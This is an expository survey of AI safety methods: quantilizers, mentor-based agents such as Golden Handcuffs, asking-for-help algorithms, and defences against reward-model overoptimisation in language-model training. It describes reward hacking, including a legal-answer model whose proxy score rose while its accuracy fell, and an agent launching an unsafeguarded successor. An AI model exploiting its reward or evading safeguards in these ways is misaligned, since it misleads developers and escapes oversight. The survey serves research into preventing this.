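To be sure of eventually finding the best policy in any environment, a learner must try every sequence of actions, including any that destroy it, because any sequence it hasn't tried might lead to the highest rewards. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) credits this result to a 2021 paper by Cohen, Catt and Hutter. Trying everything makes even rare traps hard to avoid. If each of 500 untried actions has an independent 1% chance of being a trap, an agent that tries them all has less than a 1% chance of surviving.

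Exploring less doesn't solve the problem. *AIXI*, an idealised Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable environment, explores only when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile. It may stop exploring before it has found a good policy, and with an unlucky prior it may still enter a trap.

Some guarantees overlook irreversible harm because they evaluate the agent only from the state it has reached. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that has chosen Hell then counts as a success, since all its later actions are equally bad. Policy regret would include the loss from choosing Hell. Other guarantees assume that the agent already knows which actions are dangerous, or has a policy known to be safe. An agent with neither can still act safely by relying on people or programs that already behave safely.

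### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* needs only a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as a model of what people do in the same situation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarises the proposal, which she presented in 2016. The agent ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left. (Everitt and colleagues' quantilising agent does much the same with a distribution that treats all states alike.)

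Write *B*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer takes each action it keeps with probability *B*(*a*)/*q* and never takes the others. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the agent keeps part of its probability.) Let *c*(*a*) be a *hidden cost*, a harm of zero or more that the proxy reward leaves out. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most

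Σ (*B*(*a*)/*q*) · *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) · Σ *B*(*a*) · *c*(*a*).

The last sum is the expected hidden cost of simply imitating the trusted distribution, so quantilizing multiplies that cost by at most 1/*q*.

Suppose a program picks trading plans by their profit, and one human plan in 10,000 would crash the market. If a crash has a hidden cost of 1 and nothing else has any, imitating people has an expected hidden cost of 0.0001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.01, which means at most a 1% chance of a crash. It reaches this limit only if every plan that would cause a crash is among the most profitable 1%. In that case, a program that maximises profit might cause a crash every time.

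A smaller *q* brings more profit but weakens the bound. If the profits of human plans follow a bell curve, the figures are:

| Fraction *q* | Average profit, in standard deviations above the human average | Limit on expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.1 |

In each successive row, *q* is ten times smaller, so the limit is ten times larger, but the extra profit shrinks. If one standard deviation of profit is worth 0.02 on a scale where a crash is a loss of 1, *q* = 0.01 gives the highest guaranteed total of the four values of *q*, about 0.043. At *q* = 0.001, the guaranteed total is negative.

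Quantilizing is also a form of maximin. The uncertainty set contains every hidden cost whose average under the trusted distribution is at most some level *k*, here 0.0001. If a policy makes one action *t* times as likely as the trusted distribution does, the adversary can put all the hidden cost on that action, giving the policy an expected cost of *tk*. The worst-case expected cost is therefore *k* times the largest such ratio. Among policies whose ratio never exceeds 1/*q*, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring actions to the limit and never takes the others.

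A KL penalty doesn't limit this ratio for each action, so it could fail to stop the worthless one-in-a-million output. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 produces that output with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, however much the proxy overstates its value.

### Where quantilizing breaks down

Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. If the trading program picks a new plan every day for 100 days, with a 1% chance of a crash each day, the chance of at least one crash is 63%, compared with 1% for the human traders.

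A quantilizer that chooses step by step is much less safe when harm requires a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and people take each one 1% of the time, independently. People then cause the disaster with probability 10⁻²⁰. If each step has the highest proxy reward among the actions available at that point, a stepwise quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes all ten with certainty.

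The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over whole plans, so that the factor of 100 covers the entire sequence. But it then has little room to improve on people. If a total fraction of 0.01 is spread evenly over 100 independent daily choices, the agent discards only the worst 4.5% of options each day.

The bound also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out is harmful. But people do many useful things that nobody thought to reward. Suppose half of all human plans bring a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden harm of 1. People break even on average, but the quantilizer may select only harmful plans and lose 1 every time. MIRI lists ordinary actions with very high or very low value as a second weak point, and notes that a lot depends on how designers specify the trusted distribution.

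These problems help explain why LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The quantilizer seems best suited to a single decision where people already act very safely and moderately better results would be enough.

### Golden Handcuffs

A quantilizer stays close to trusted behaviour all the time. Another approach lets the agent optimise freely in familiar situations and hand control to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy, in unfamiliar ones. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) developed such an agent. It judges its plans pessimistically across several models of the world, and uses a method based on Thompson sampling to decide when to consult its mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does about as well as the mentor, but they did not prove how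 quickly this happens.

Ebtekar and Cohen get similar behaviour from a simpler agent that maximises expected reward. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes hypotheses that allow a reward of −*L*, for some large *L*. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects them to continue. A new scheme could then raise its reward by at most 1 a step, while even a small chance of −*L* could lower its expected reward by far more. The design is called Golden Handcuffs because of this imbalance.

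The agent measures a policy's *value* as its discounted average reward, so a constant reward of 0.8 forever is worth 0.8. Unless a mentor is already in control, it does the following at step *t*:

1. It computes the highest value that any policy has under its current beliefs. If this is −1 or less, it lets a mentor choose the action. This is the *override*.
2. With probability *t*^(−1/3), it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for ln *t* / (6(1 − *γ*)) steps, where *γ* is the discount factor. The agent never experiments on its own, so this is how it learns about strategies it would otherwise neglect.
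3. In all other cases, it takes the action it considers best.

The override needs only a small suspicion. Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the hypothesis that all rewards from now on will be −*L*. It can expect at most 1 a step otherwise, so its value is at most

(1 − *p*) · 1 + *p* · (−*L*) = 1 − *p*(*L* + 1).

This is −1 or less whenever *p* is at least 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent −*L* is enough.

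The agent's suspicion of untried actions comes from a prior like AIXI's, which gives every program that could be generating the agent's experience a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. Suppose the agent has never opened a certain valve. One program describes the real world. Another is identical except that all rewards become −*L* once someone opens the valve. Both have predicted everything correctly so far, so their relative odds still depend only on the length of the extra instruction. If that instruction is short, opening the valve looks dangerous to the agent, even if its designers never thought of the valve.

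This reasoning doesn't make the agent treat every familiar step as dangerous, even though some program also predicts disaster on step 5,000, for example. That program loses all its weight when step 5,000 passes without incident. There are too many step numbers for each to have a short description, so such programs have only limited weight in total.

### How much the agent relies on its mentors

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the override acts only a limited number of times, provided that real rewards are never negative. Let *w* be the prior weight of the true environment. Whenever the agent expects a negative reward and doesn't get one, hypotheses that predicted it lose ground to the truth. This can happen only so much: the probabilities that the agent assigns to a negative reward on the next step add up to at most ln(1/*w*) over its whole life. The override requires a discounted average probability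 of at least 1/*L* for negative rewards, and looking ahead adds a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*). The expected number of overrides is therefore at most

*L* / (1 − *γ*) · ln(1/*w*).

With *L* = 999, *γ* = 0.99 and *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is 999 × 100 × 69.3, or about 6.9 million steps. At one step a second, a mentor would be in charge for at most about 80 days in total, and possibly far less. But a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ suits an environment that 100 bits can describe, which is about a dozen characters of text. For an environment that takes a million bits, the bound is 69 billion steps.

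Scheduled exploration adds to the mentors' workload. At step one million with *γ* = 0.99, the agent starts a mentor episode on 1% of the steps it controls, and each episode lasts about 230 steps. Mentors therefore act about 70% of the time, even without overrides. The share falls to about 26% at step one billion and 4% at step one trillion. It tends to zero, as the theory predicts, but too slowly for most designers.

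The theorem on performance compares the agent's value at each step with that of the best mentor from the same point. Over *T* steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) log *T*, so in the long run the agent does almost as well as the best mentor, or better, at nearly every step. But the constants are enormous. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so their sum can never exceed *T*, and the proven limit is useful only when it is below *T*. For a single mentor and the values of *L*, *γ* and *w* above, that takes about 2 × 10²⁵ steps, far more than the trillion steps of even a very long run.

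The comparison also starts from the agent's current state, so an agent already in a trap could satisfy it. Protection against traps requires a separate theorem.

### Unprecedented events

Let *E* be an event that a program can recognise from the agent's history up to its latest action, such as opening the valve while the tank is full. Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can do so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

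*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*),

the agent's own optimising never brings about *E* before a mentor has done so. *C* is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the event.

The theorem covers every sufficiently simple event, including ways of earning reward that the designers never imagined. If the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would take" is also a simple event, and with a large enough *L* the agent never takes such an action. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this approach with an earlier scheme in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions. The mentors only have to act safely themselves, which is easier than recognising every dangerous proposal.

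Once a mentor has brought about an event, the protection weakens gradually. The optimising policy can be responsible for the *n*th occurrence only if

*n* · (log₂(*n* + 1))² > *L* · 2^(−*K*(*E*) − *C*).

If the right-hand side is 100, the first nine occurrences must all come from mentors.

The difficulty is that the theorem requires a large *L*, which doubles with each extra bit in an event's description. With *L* = 999, *K*(*E*) and *C* together can be no more than 9 bits, which is enough to describe very few events. An event whose description takes 1,000 bits needs an *L* of at least 10³⁰¹, even if *C* is zero. The limit on overrides is proportional to *L*, so it would rise to about 10³⁰⁵ steps, and the agent might leave everything to its mentors. Both theorems are worst-case statements, and an agent with a moderate *L* might be much safer and more independent than they imply. Only experiments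 could show this, and Ebtekar and Cohen report none.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A third approach measures unfamiliarity by distance from past situations, so it needs no prior over programs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the agent's payoff in each round as its chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. The product of these payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Small risks add up, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

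The agent never observes these payoffs, since nobody sees the probability of an accident that didn't happen. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want *total* regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, and the agent to ask in a shrinking share of rounds.

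The main assumption, *local generalisation*, is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as copying what the mentor would do now. The extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent doesn't need to know the constant, but it must be able to tell how far a situation is from those it has asked about.

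Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent which asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof places situations at random on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky near the section's middle. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others.

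Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It then has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, where it is wrong about half the time. With a constant of 1, each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Asking once in every section would solve this case, but an adversary who expected that could use more sections.

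The agent therefore also needs to know a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. This class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. In the proof, simplicity is measured by the class's VC or Littlestone dimension, which are standard ways to describe how many arbitrary patterns of decisions a class can fit. With the VC dimension, situations must also come from distributions that aren't too concentrated in any one place.

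The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. To keep learning, it asks the mentor in a small, random share of rounds. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights. The agent takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has taken the same action in a nearby situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

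The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each mistake cheap. For a million rounds and situations that a single number describes, the agent makes on the order of 100 mistakes. Each adds a risk of around 0.0001, for a total of about 0.01. It asks about 100,000 questions at random and up to about 10,000 because a situation is unfamiliar. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which could be large.)

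*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* generalises the proof and reduces the number of questions, at the price of slightly higher regret. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, questions grow as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) in the original analysis and *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) in the newer one. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, a million rounds require:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions, 2024 analysis | Regret | Questions, 2025 analysis | Regret |
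|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 0.28 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

If ten numbers describe each situation, the newer algorithm would need about 10²² rounds before it asked for help in only a tenth of them. Medical images and road scenes take far more than ten numbers to describe, unless someone finds a compact description in which similar cases carry similar risks.

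### Earning reward as well as staying safe

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to Markov decision processes with rewards, no resets and irreversible actions. It measures regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each then follows its own trajectory. Regret therefore includes the full loss from falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, unlike in the performance theorem for Golden Handcuffs.

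The same algorithm works unchanged. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the same behaviour meets the safety bound for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof uses payoff functions that represent the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Because the agent meets the bound for all of these, it reaches much the same states as the mentor would have, and so earns nearly the same total payoff. Its average regret per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both fall to zero, even with infinitely many states. According to the paper, this is the first such guarantee for environments of this kind.

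### What mentors can't provide

Golden Handcuffs can't run as described, because no program can compute its beliefs exactly. Cohen and Hutter showed how to limit the protection to events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting agent is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate the right kind of prior, but this is still speculative. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm can run, but it is slow because it updates a weight for every policy in its class. In the one-number case above, a class with a VC dimension of 2 may need about 170 billion weights.

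These methods also give up good outcomes. Golden Handcuffs treats harmless and disastrous new events alike. If a result would take more skill than any mentor has, achieving it would be unprecedented, and the agent may never do so. More adventurous mentors would widen what the agent can do, but someone would first have to establish that they are safe. The agents that ask for help aim only to match their mentor. An earlier algorithm by Kosoy instead earns a reward that approaches the best possible, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But it assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses.

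All the mentor-based guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's regret is 0.03, the agent has an 87% chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. Even a careful mentor may fail when taking over partway through. A backup driver who is safe at the wheel all day may not be safe when taking over an unfamiliar car at speed. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the consequences of what other policies have done.

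Finally, the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the successor. Ebtekar and Cohen leave this problem open. Their theorem would prevent the first such launch if a short enough program could recognise it, but a program that can tell a dangerous successor from the ordinary software mentors start every day probably has to be long. A quantilizer has some protection, because it rarely delegates to a maximiser if people rarely do. If one human action in a million would start a maximiser, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 starts one at most once in 10,000 choices.

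## Caution toward learned reward models in language-model training

Nobody can write a program that measures whether a chatbot's answer is good, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy reward, and it is least reliable on the kinds of answers that people rarely judged.

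### How a reward model learns, and how selection finds its errors

People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Under the usual assumption, called the *Bradley–Terry model*, each answer *y* has a hidden reward *r*(*y*), and a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)))).

An answer whose reward is 1 higher than another's therefore wins about 73% of comparisons between them. To build the reward model, the developer takes a language model, makes it output a single number instead of text, and adjusts it to make people's choices as probable as possible.

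Developers commonly use a learned reward model in two ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N answers and the developer returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This training usually includes a KL penalty, which already guards against a limited set of reward errors.

Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, where the score equals the true quality plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, an answer with score *s* has an expected quality of

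*s* · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If answer quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of a high score is error on average. When both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of about 2.5 but an average quality of about 1.25.

In this model, harder selection still improves quality, just by less than the score suggests. Rare large errors do more damage. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. Best-of-10 returns such an answer 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. (Like a quantilizer, best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, which protects only if N is small.)

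### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the damage from optimising against a learned reward model without collecting human judgements at every step. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked the scores from both the small model and the gold model.

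The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

best-of-N: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the optimised policy is no better than the original. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The best-of-N formula came from data with N up to 1,000 and later predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

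Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the language model larger hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked. The KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

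Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) and its relatives, even though these methods adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and added the amount of preference data to the formula, so developers can work out how far to optimise with the data they have.

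The role of *d* is in some doubt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight *λ*, the gain in the reward being optimised is exactly

*λ* · [KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) + KL(*π*₀ ‖ *π*)],

which need not grow in proportion to *d*. The proof is short. The best policy makes log(*π*/*π*₀) equal to *r*/*λ* plus a constant, so averaging this under *π*, averaging it under *π*₀ and subtracting gives the result. In the earlier case with two rewards and a penalty of weight 1, the two divergences are 0.11 and 0.12, and the regularised policy did gain 0.23. The theorem concerns whatever reward the policy optimises, so with a flawed reward model it says how fast the score can rise, not the quality.

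Updating a reward model with fresh data doesn't always prevent overoptimisation. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a reward model during training with judgements from a stronger "expert" model. When the reward model learned only the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. A reward model that also learned to reproduce the expert's written feedback was more robust.

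A small KL divergence does not prove that training is safe either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

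### Asking several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues built on this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The method has three steps:

1. Train several reward models, typically three to ten, on the same kind of comparisons but from different starting points.
2. Score each answer with all of them.
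3. Combine the scores into one number and optimise that.

They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the lowest score is maximin with the ensemble as the uncertainty set. The imagined adversary may pick a different member for each answer, so the average of the lowest scores can be below every member's own average, as with step-by-step planning in inverse reward design. It is never above any member's average, so it is a valid lower bound on the true average if one of the members is right.

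Using an ensemble of reward models depends on its members disagreeing where they are wrong. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) shows in small grid tasks why they often do. The training data hardly constrain a network's output in unfamiliar situations, so a single network may accidentally give some of these situations very high rewards. New agents trained on such a reward pursued these false peaks. An ensemble of five networks flattened the peaks and, in one task, eliminated the failures.

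In language models, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found ensembles much more robust than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of learning from text) and not just trained separately on preferences. It also found answers that every member overrated. If all ten members overrate long answers by 2 points, the average, the minimum and the variance-penalized average all overrate them by 2 points, because the members' errors are identical.

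Adding members to an ensemble does little to reduce the errors they share. Suppose each member's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average's error then has variance 0.55 with ten members and 0.505 with a hundred. With only two members whose errors were independent, the variance would be 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges, which may share training data, architecture and preference signals. It bounds how much such a panel can overrate the answer it selects, assuming the judges' joint errors are light-tailed (strictly, sub-Gaussian). The bound does not cover a rare, enormous error that all the judges share.

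### Pricing the worst case

Averaging ignores disagreement, and taking the minimum lets one dissenting member decide everything. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that runs from one to the other. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let *p* be the distribution of an answer's possible rewards, for example the scores of an ensemble. An adversary may replace *p* with any other distribution *Q*, but has to pay for the change:

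value = min over *Q* of E*Q*[*r*] + *β* · KL(*Q* ‖ *p*).

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−*r*/*β*) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting this choice gives the *entropic* value

−*β* · log E*ₚ*[exp(−*r*/*β*)].

The weight *β* is the price of pessimism, so a *higher* weight means a *less* cautious agent.

Take one answer with a sure reward of 1, and another with a 90% chance of 2 and a 10% chance of −3. The second might be an answer that nine of ten reward models like and one rejects. Its average is 1.5. At weight 1, its entropic value is

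−log(0.9 · e⁻² + 0.1 · e³) = −log(2.13) ≈ −0.76.

The adversary has raised the chance of −3 from 10% to 94%, so the agent picks the sure reward. At weight 10, the adversary raises that chance only to 15%. The uncertain answer is then worth 1.37, so the agent picks it. The agent's choice changes at a weight of about 3.3.

As the weight grows, the entropic value approaches the average, and as it shrinks towards zero the value approaches the minimum. If the rewards follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the value is exactly *μ* − *σ*²/(2*β*), which is Coste and colleagues' variance penalty with a particular coefficient. The uncertain answer is far from a bell curve, so for it the two rules differ:

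| Weight *β* | Entropic value | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.77 | −9.75 |
| 1 | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.39 |

With a weight of 0.1, the variance penalty scores the uncertain answer far below −3, the lowest reward it could receive. With a weight of 3, the penalty is too weak and the uncertain answer is chosen, while the entropic rule still picks the sure one.

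Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. Their contribution is to make explicit the assumption behind each older rule: the average suits a policy under a heavy KL penalty, the minimum suits a reward model that could be wrong by any amount, and the variance penalty suits roughly symmetric uncertainty. They suggest setting *β* to the weight of the policy's KL penalty, which saves the designer a choice. But they accept that the two weights needn't be equal, because the KL weight limits how far the policy moves, while *β* reflects how little the designer trusts the scores.

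A common Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty gives the formula with both minus signs removed. This version is optimistic: at weight 1, it values the uncertain answer at 1.90, above its average. Putting a probability distribution over rewards is therefore not enough to make an agent cautious, and the caution in the original derivation comes from its adversary.

In practice, the distribution *p* is the weak point. With five ensemble members, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. Even a perfect estimate helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's actual errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) formally assumes that the expected size of the error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Its method discounts rewards when ensemble members or annotators disagree, and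 it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators. Those tests don't show that the assumption holds for language models. The assumption fails when ensemble members or annotators share an error, because they agree and the measured uncertainty stays low.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach measures how unfamiliar an answer is, which takes only one reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it to best-of-N:

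1. Freeze the reward model and record the activity of one of its internal layers as it reads an answer.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict that activity, using ordinary answers from the language model.
3. For each new answer, take the squared prediction error as the measure of unfamiliarity.
4. Return the answer with the highest value of score minus *λ* times error.

The method reverses a trick from exploration research, where agents earn a bonus for finding situations that such a network predicts badly.

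Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Their second network trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They then tested it on other GSM8K questions, on the harder MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, followed by the percentage at N = 512:

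| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On familiar questions the combination works well. At N = 512 it beats the reward model by 9.6 points, and it loses only 1.5 points from its own peak. (The text of the paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with N, which that drop contradicts.)

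In the other two columns, the best method ignores the reward model's score and returns the most typical-looking answer. The simplest explanation is that the score had become worse than useless on these tasks, so anything that reduced its influence helped. This is good evidence against trusting a reward model far from its training data, but it isn't evidence that pessimism extracts useful information from a bad score.

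Part of the gain may also come from format. On one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another, the reward model alone ranked a short, correct answer in the required format 976th, and the combined method ranked it first. Yu and colleagues say that the penalty favours answers that follow the required format. On arithmetic questions, answers in the usual format are more often right, but this may not hold for requests with no standard format.

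Their variations show how an unfamiliarity measure can miss novel answers. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activity about twice as accurately but gave lower peak accuracy, about 80% compared with 82% or 83% for most of the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a predictor can become so good that it also predicts unfamiliar answers well, and so fails to detect that they are unfamiliar. The choice of features also affected accuracy. With the penalty alone at N = 512, accuracy was 72.9% when the second network learned to predict a random network, compared with 79.8% when it learned to predict the reward model.

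All these answers came from an unchanged language model. Reinforcement learning against the same penalised score would be a harder test, because training could gradually shift the model toward answers that the reward model overrates and the predictor wrongly scores as familiar.

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simplified setting in which true reward is a linear function of an answer's features. Under further conditions on the networks, the pessimistic choice beats ordinary best-of-N by a margin that grows at least like √(log N), and the fraction by which its reward falls short of the best answer's becomes negligible as N grows. Real reward models don't meet these conditions, so the evidence for the method on GSM8K comes from the measurements.

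*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds a similar penalty to reinforcement learning and justifies it explicitly by a worst case. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and an adversary may change the weights as long as the mean squared effect on the rewards of ordinary answers is at most *B*. The adversary can then lower the reward of an answer with features *h* by at most √*B* · ‖*h*‖, where ‖*h*‖ measures the features relative to their usual variation. An answer five times as extreme as a typical one can lose five times as much. In practice, the penalty measures distance from the average features of ordinary answers, so an answer that exploits the reward model while keeping ordinary features incurs almost no penalty.

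### Training against the worst correlated reward

The methods so far alter the score of each answer separately. A designer can instead state how good the reward model is overall and let the adversary pick any true reward that fits this statement. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *ρ* on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy *π*₀. Scale both so that under *π*₀ they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The worst true reward for a policy *π* then gives it

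*ρ* · E*π*[proxy] − √(1 − *ρ*²) · √(χ²(*π* ‖ *π*₀) − E*π*[proxy]²).

The χ² divergence, χ²(*π* ‖ *π*₀) = Σ *π*(*a*)²/*π*₀(*a*) − 1, is another measure of distance between policies. It grows much faster than KL divergence when *π* gives high probability to actions that are rare under *π*₀.

Suppose the reference policy writes four kinds of answer equally often, the proxy scores kinds A and B at 1 and kinds C and D at −1, and the correlation *ρ* is 0.7. A policy that always writes A has an expected proxy reward of 1 and a χ² of 3, so its guarantee is 0.7 − 0.71 · √2 ≈ −0.31. It may do worse than the reference policy, which always gets 0. A policy that writes A and B equally often has the same expected proxy reward but a χ² of only 1, so the second term is zero and the guarantee is 0.7. The correlation fixes the average true reward of A and B at 0.7 but not their individual rewards, so A could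 be worth −0.31 if B is worth 1.71. The maximin policy therefore spreads its choices over all the answers that the proxy scores equally.

If the true reward is in the set, a policy improves on the reference by at least the amount in the formula. The theorem excludes policies that do anything the reference never does, because the correlation does not constrain the reward for such behaviour and the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low.

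To train a policy, Liu and colleagues collect its behaviour, use a classifier to estimate how much more often than the reference it takes each action, compute the formula, and adjust the policy to raise it. Their main rival is ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the fixed proxy minus a multiple of √χ². In the language-model test, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward:

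| Policy | Proxy reward | "True" reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| Reward-model ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |
| Maximin | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 |

The three trained policies rank in opposite orders on the proxy and on the larger model. Maximin did better than the ensemble but gained about a third less than ORPO. The comparison favored ORPO because its settings came from a search that used the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. Maximin's settings came from its own worst-case value.

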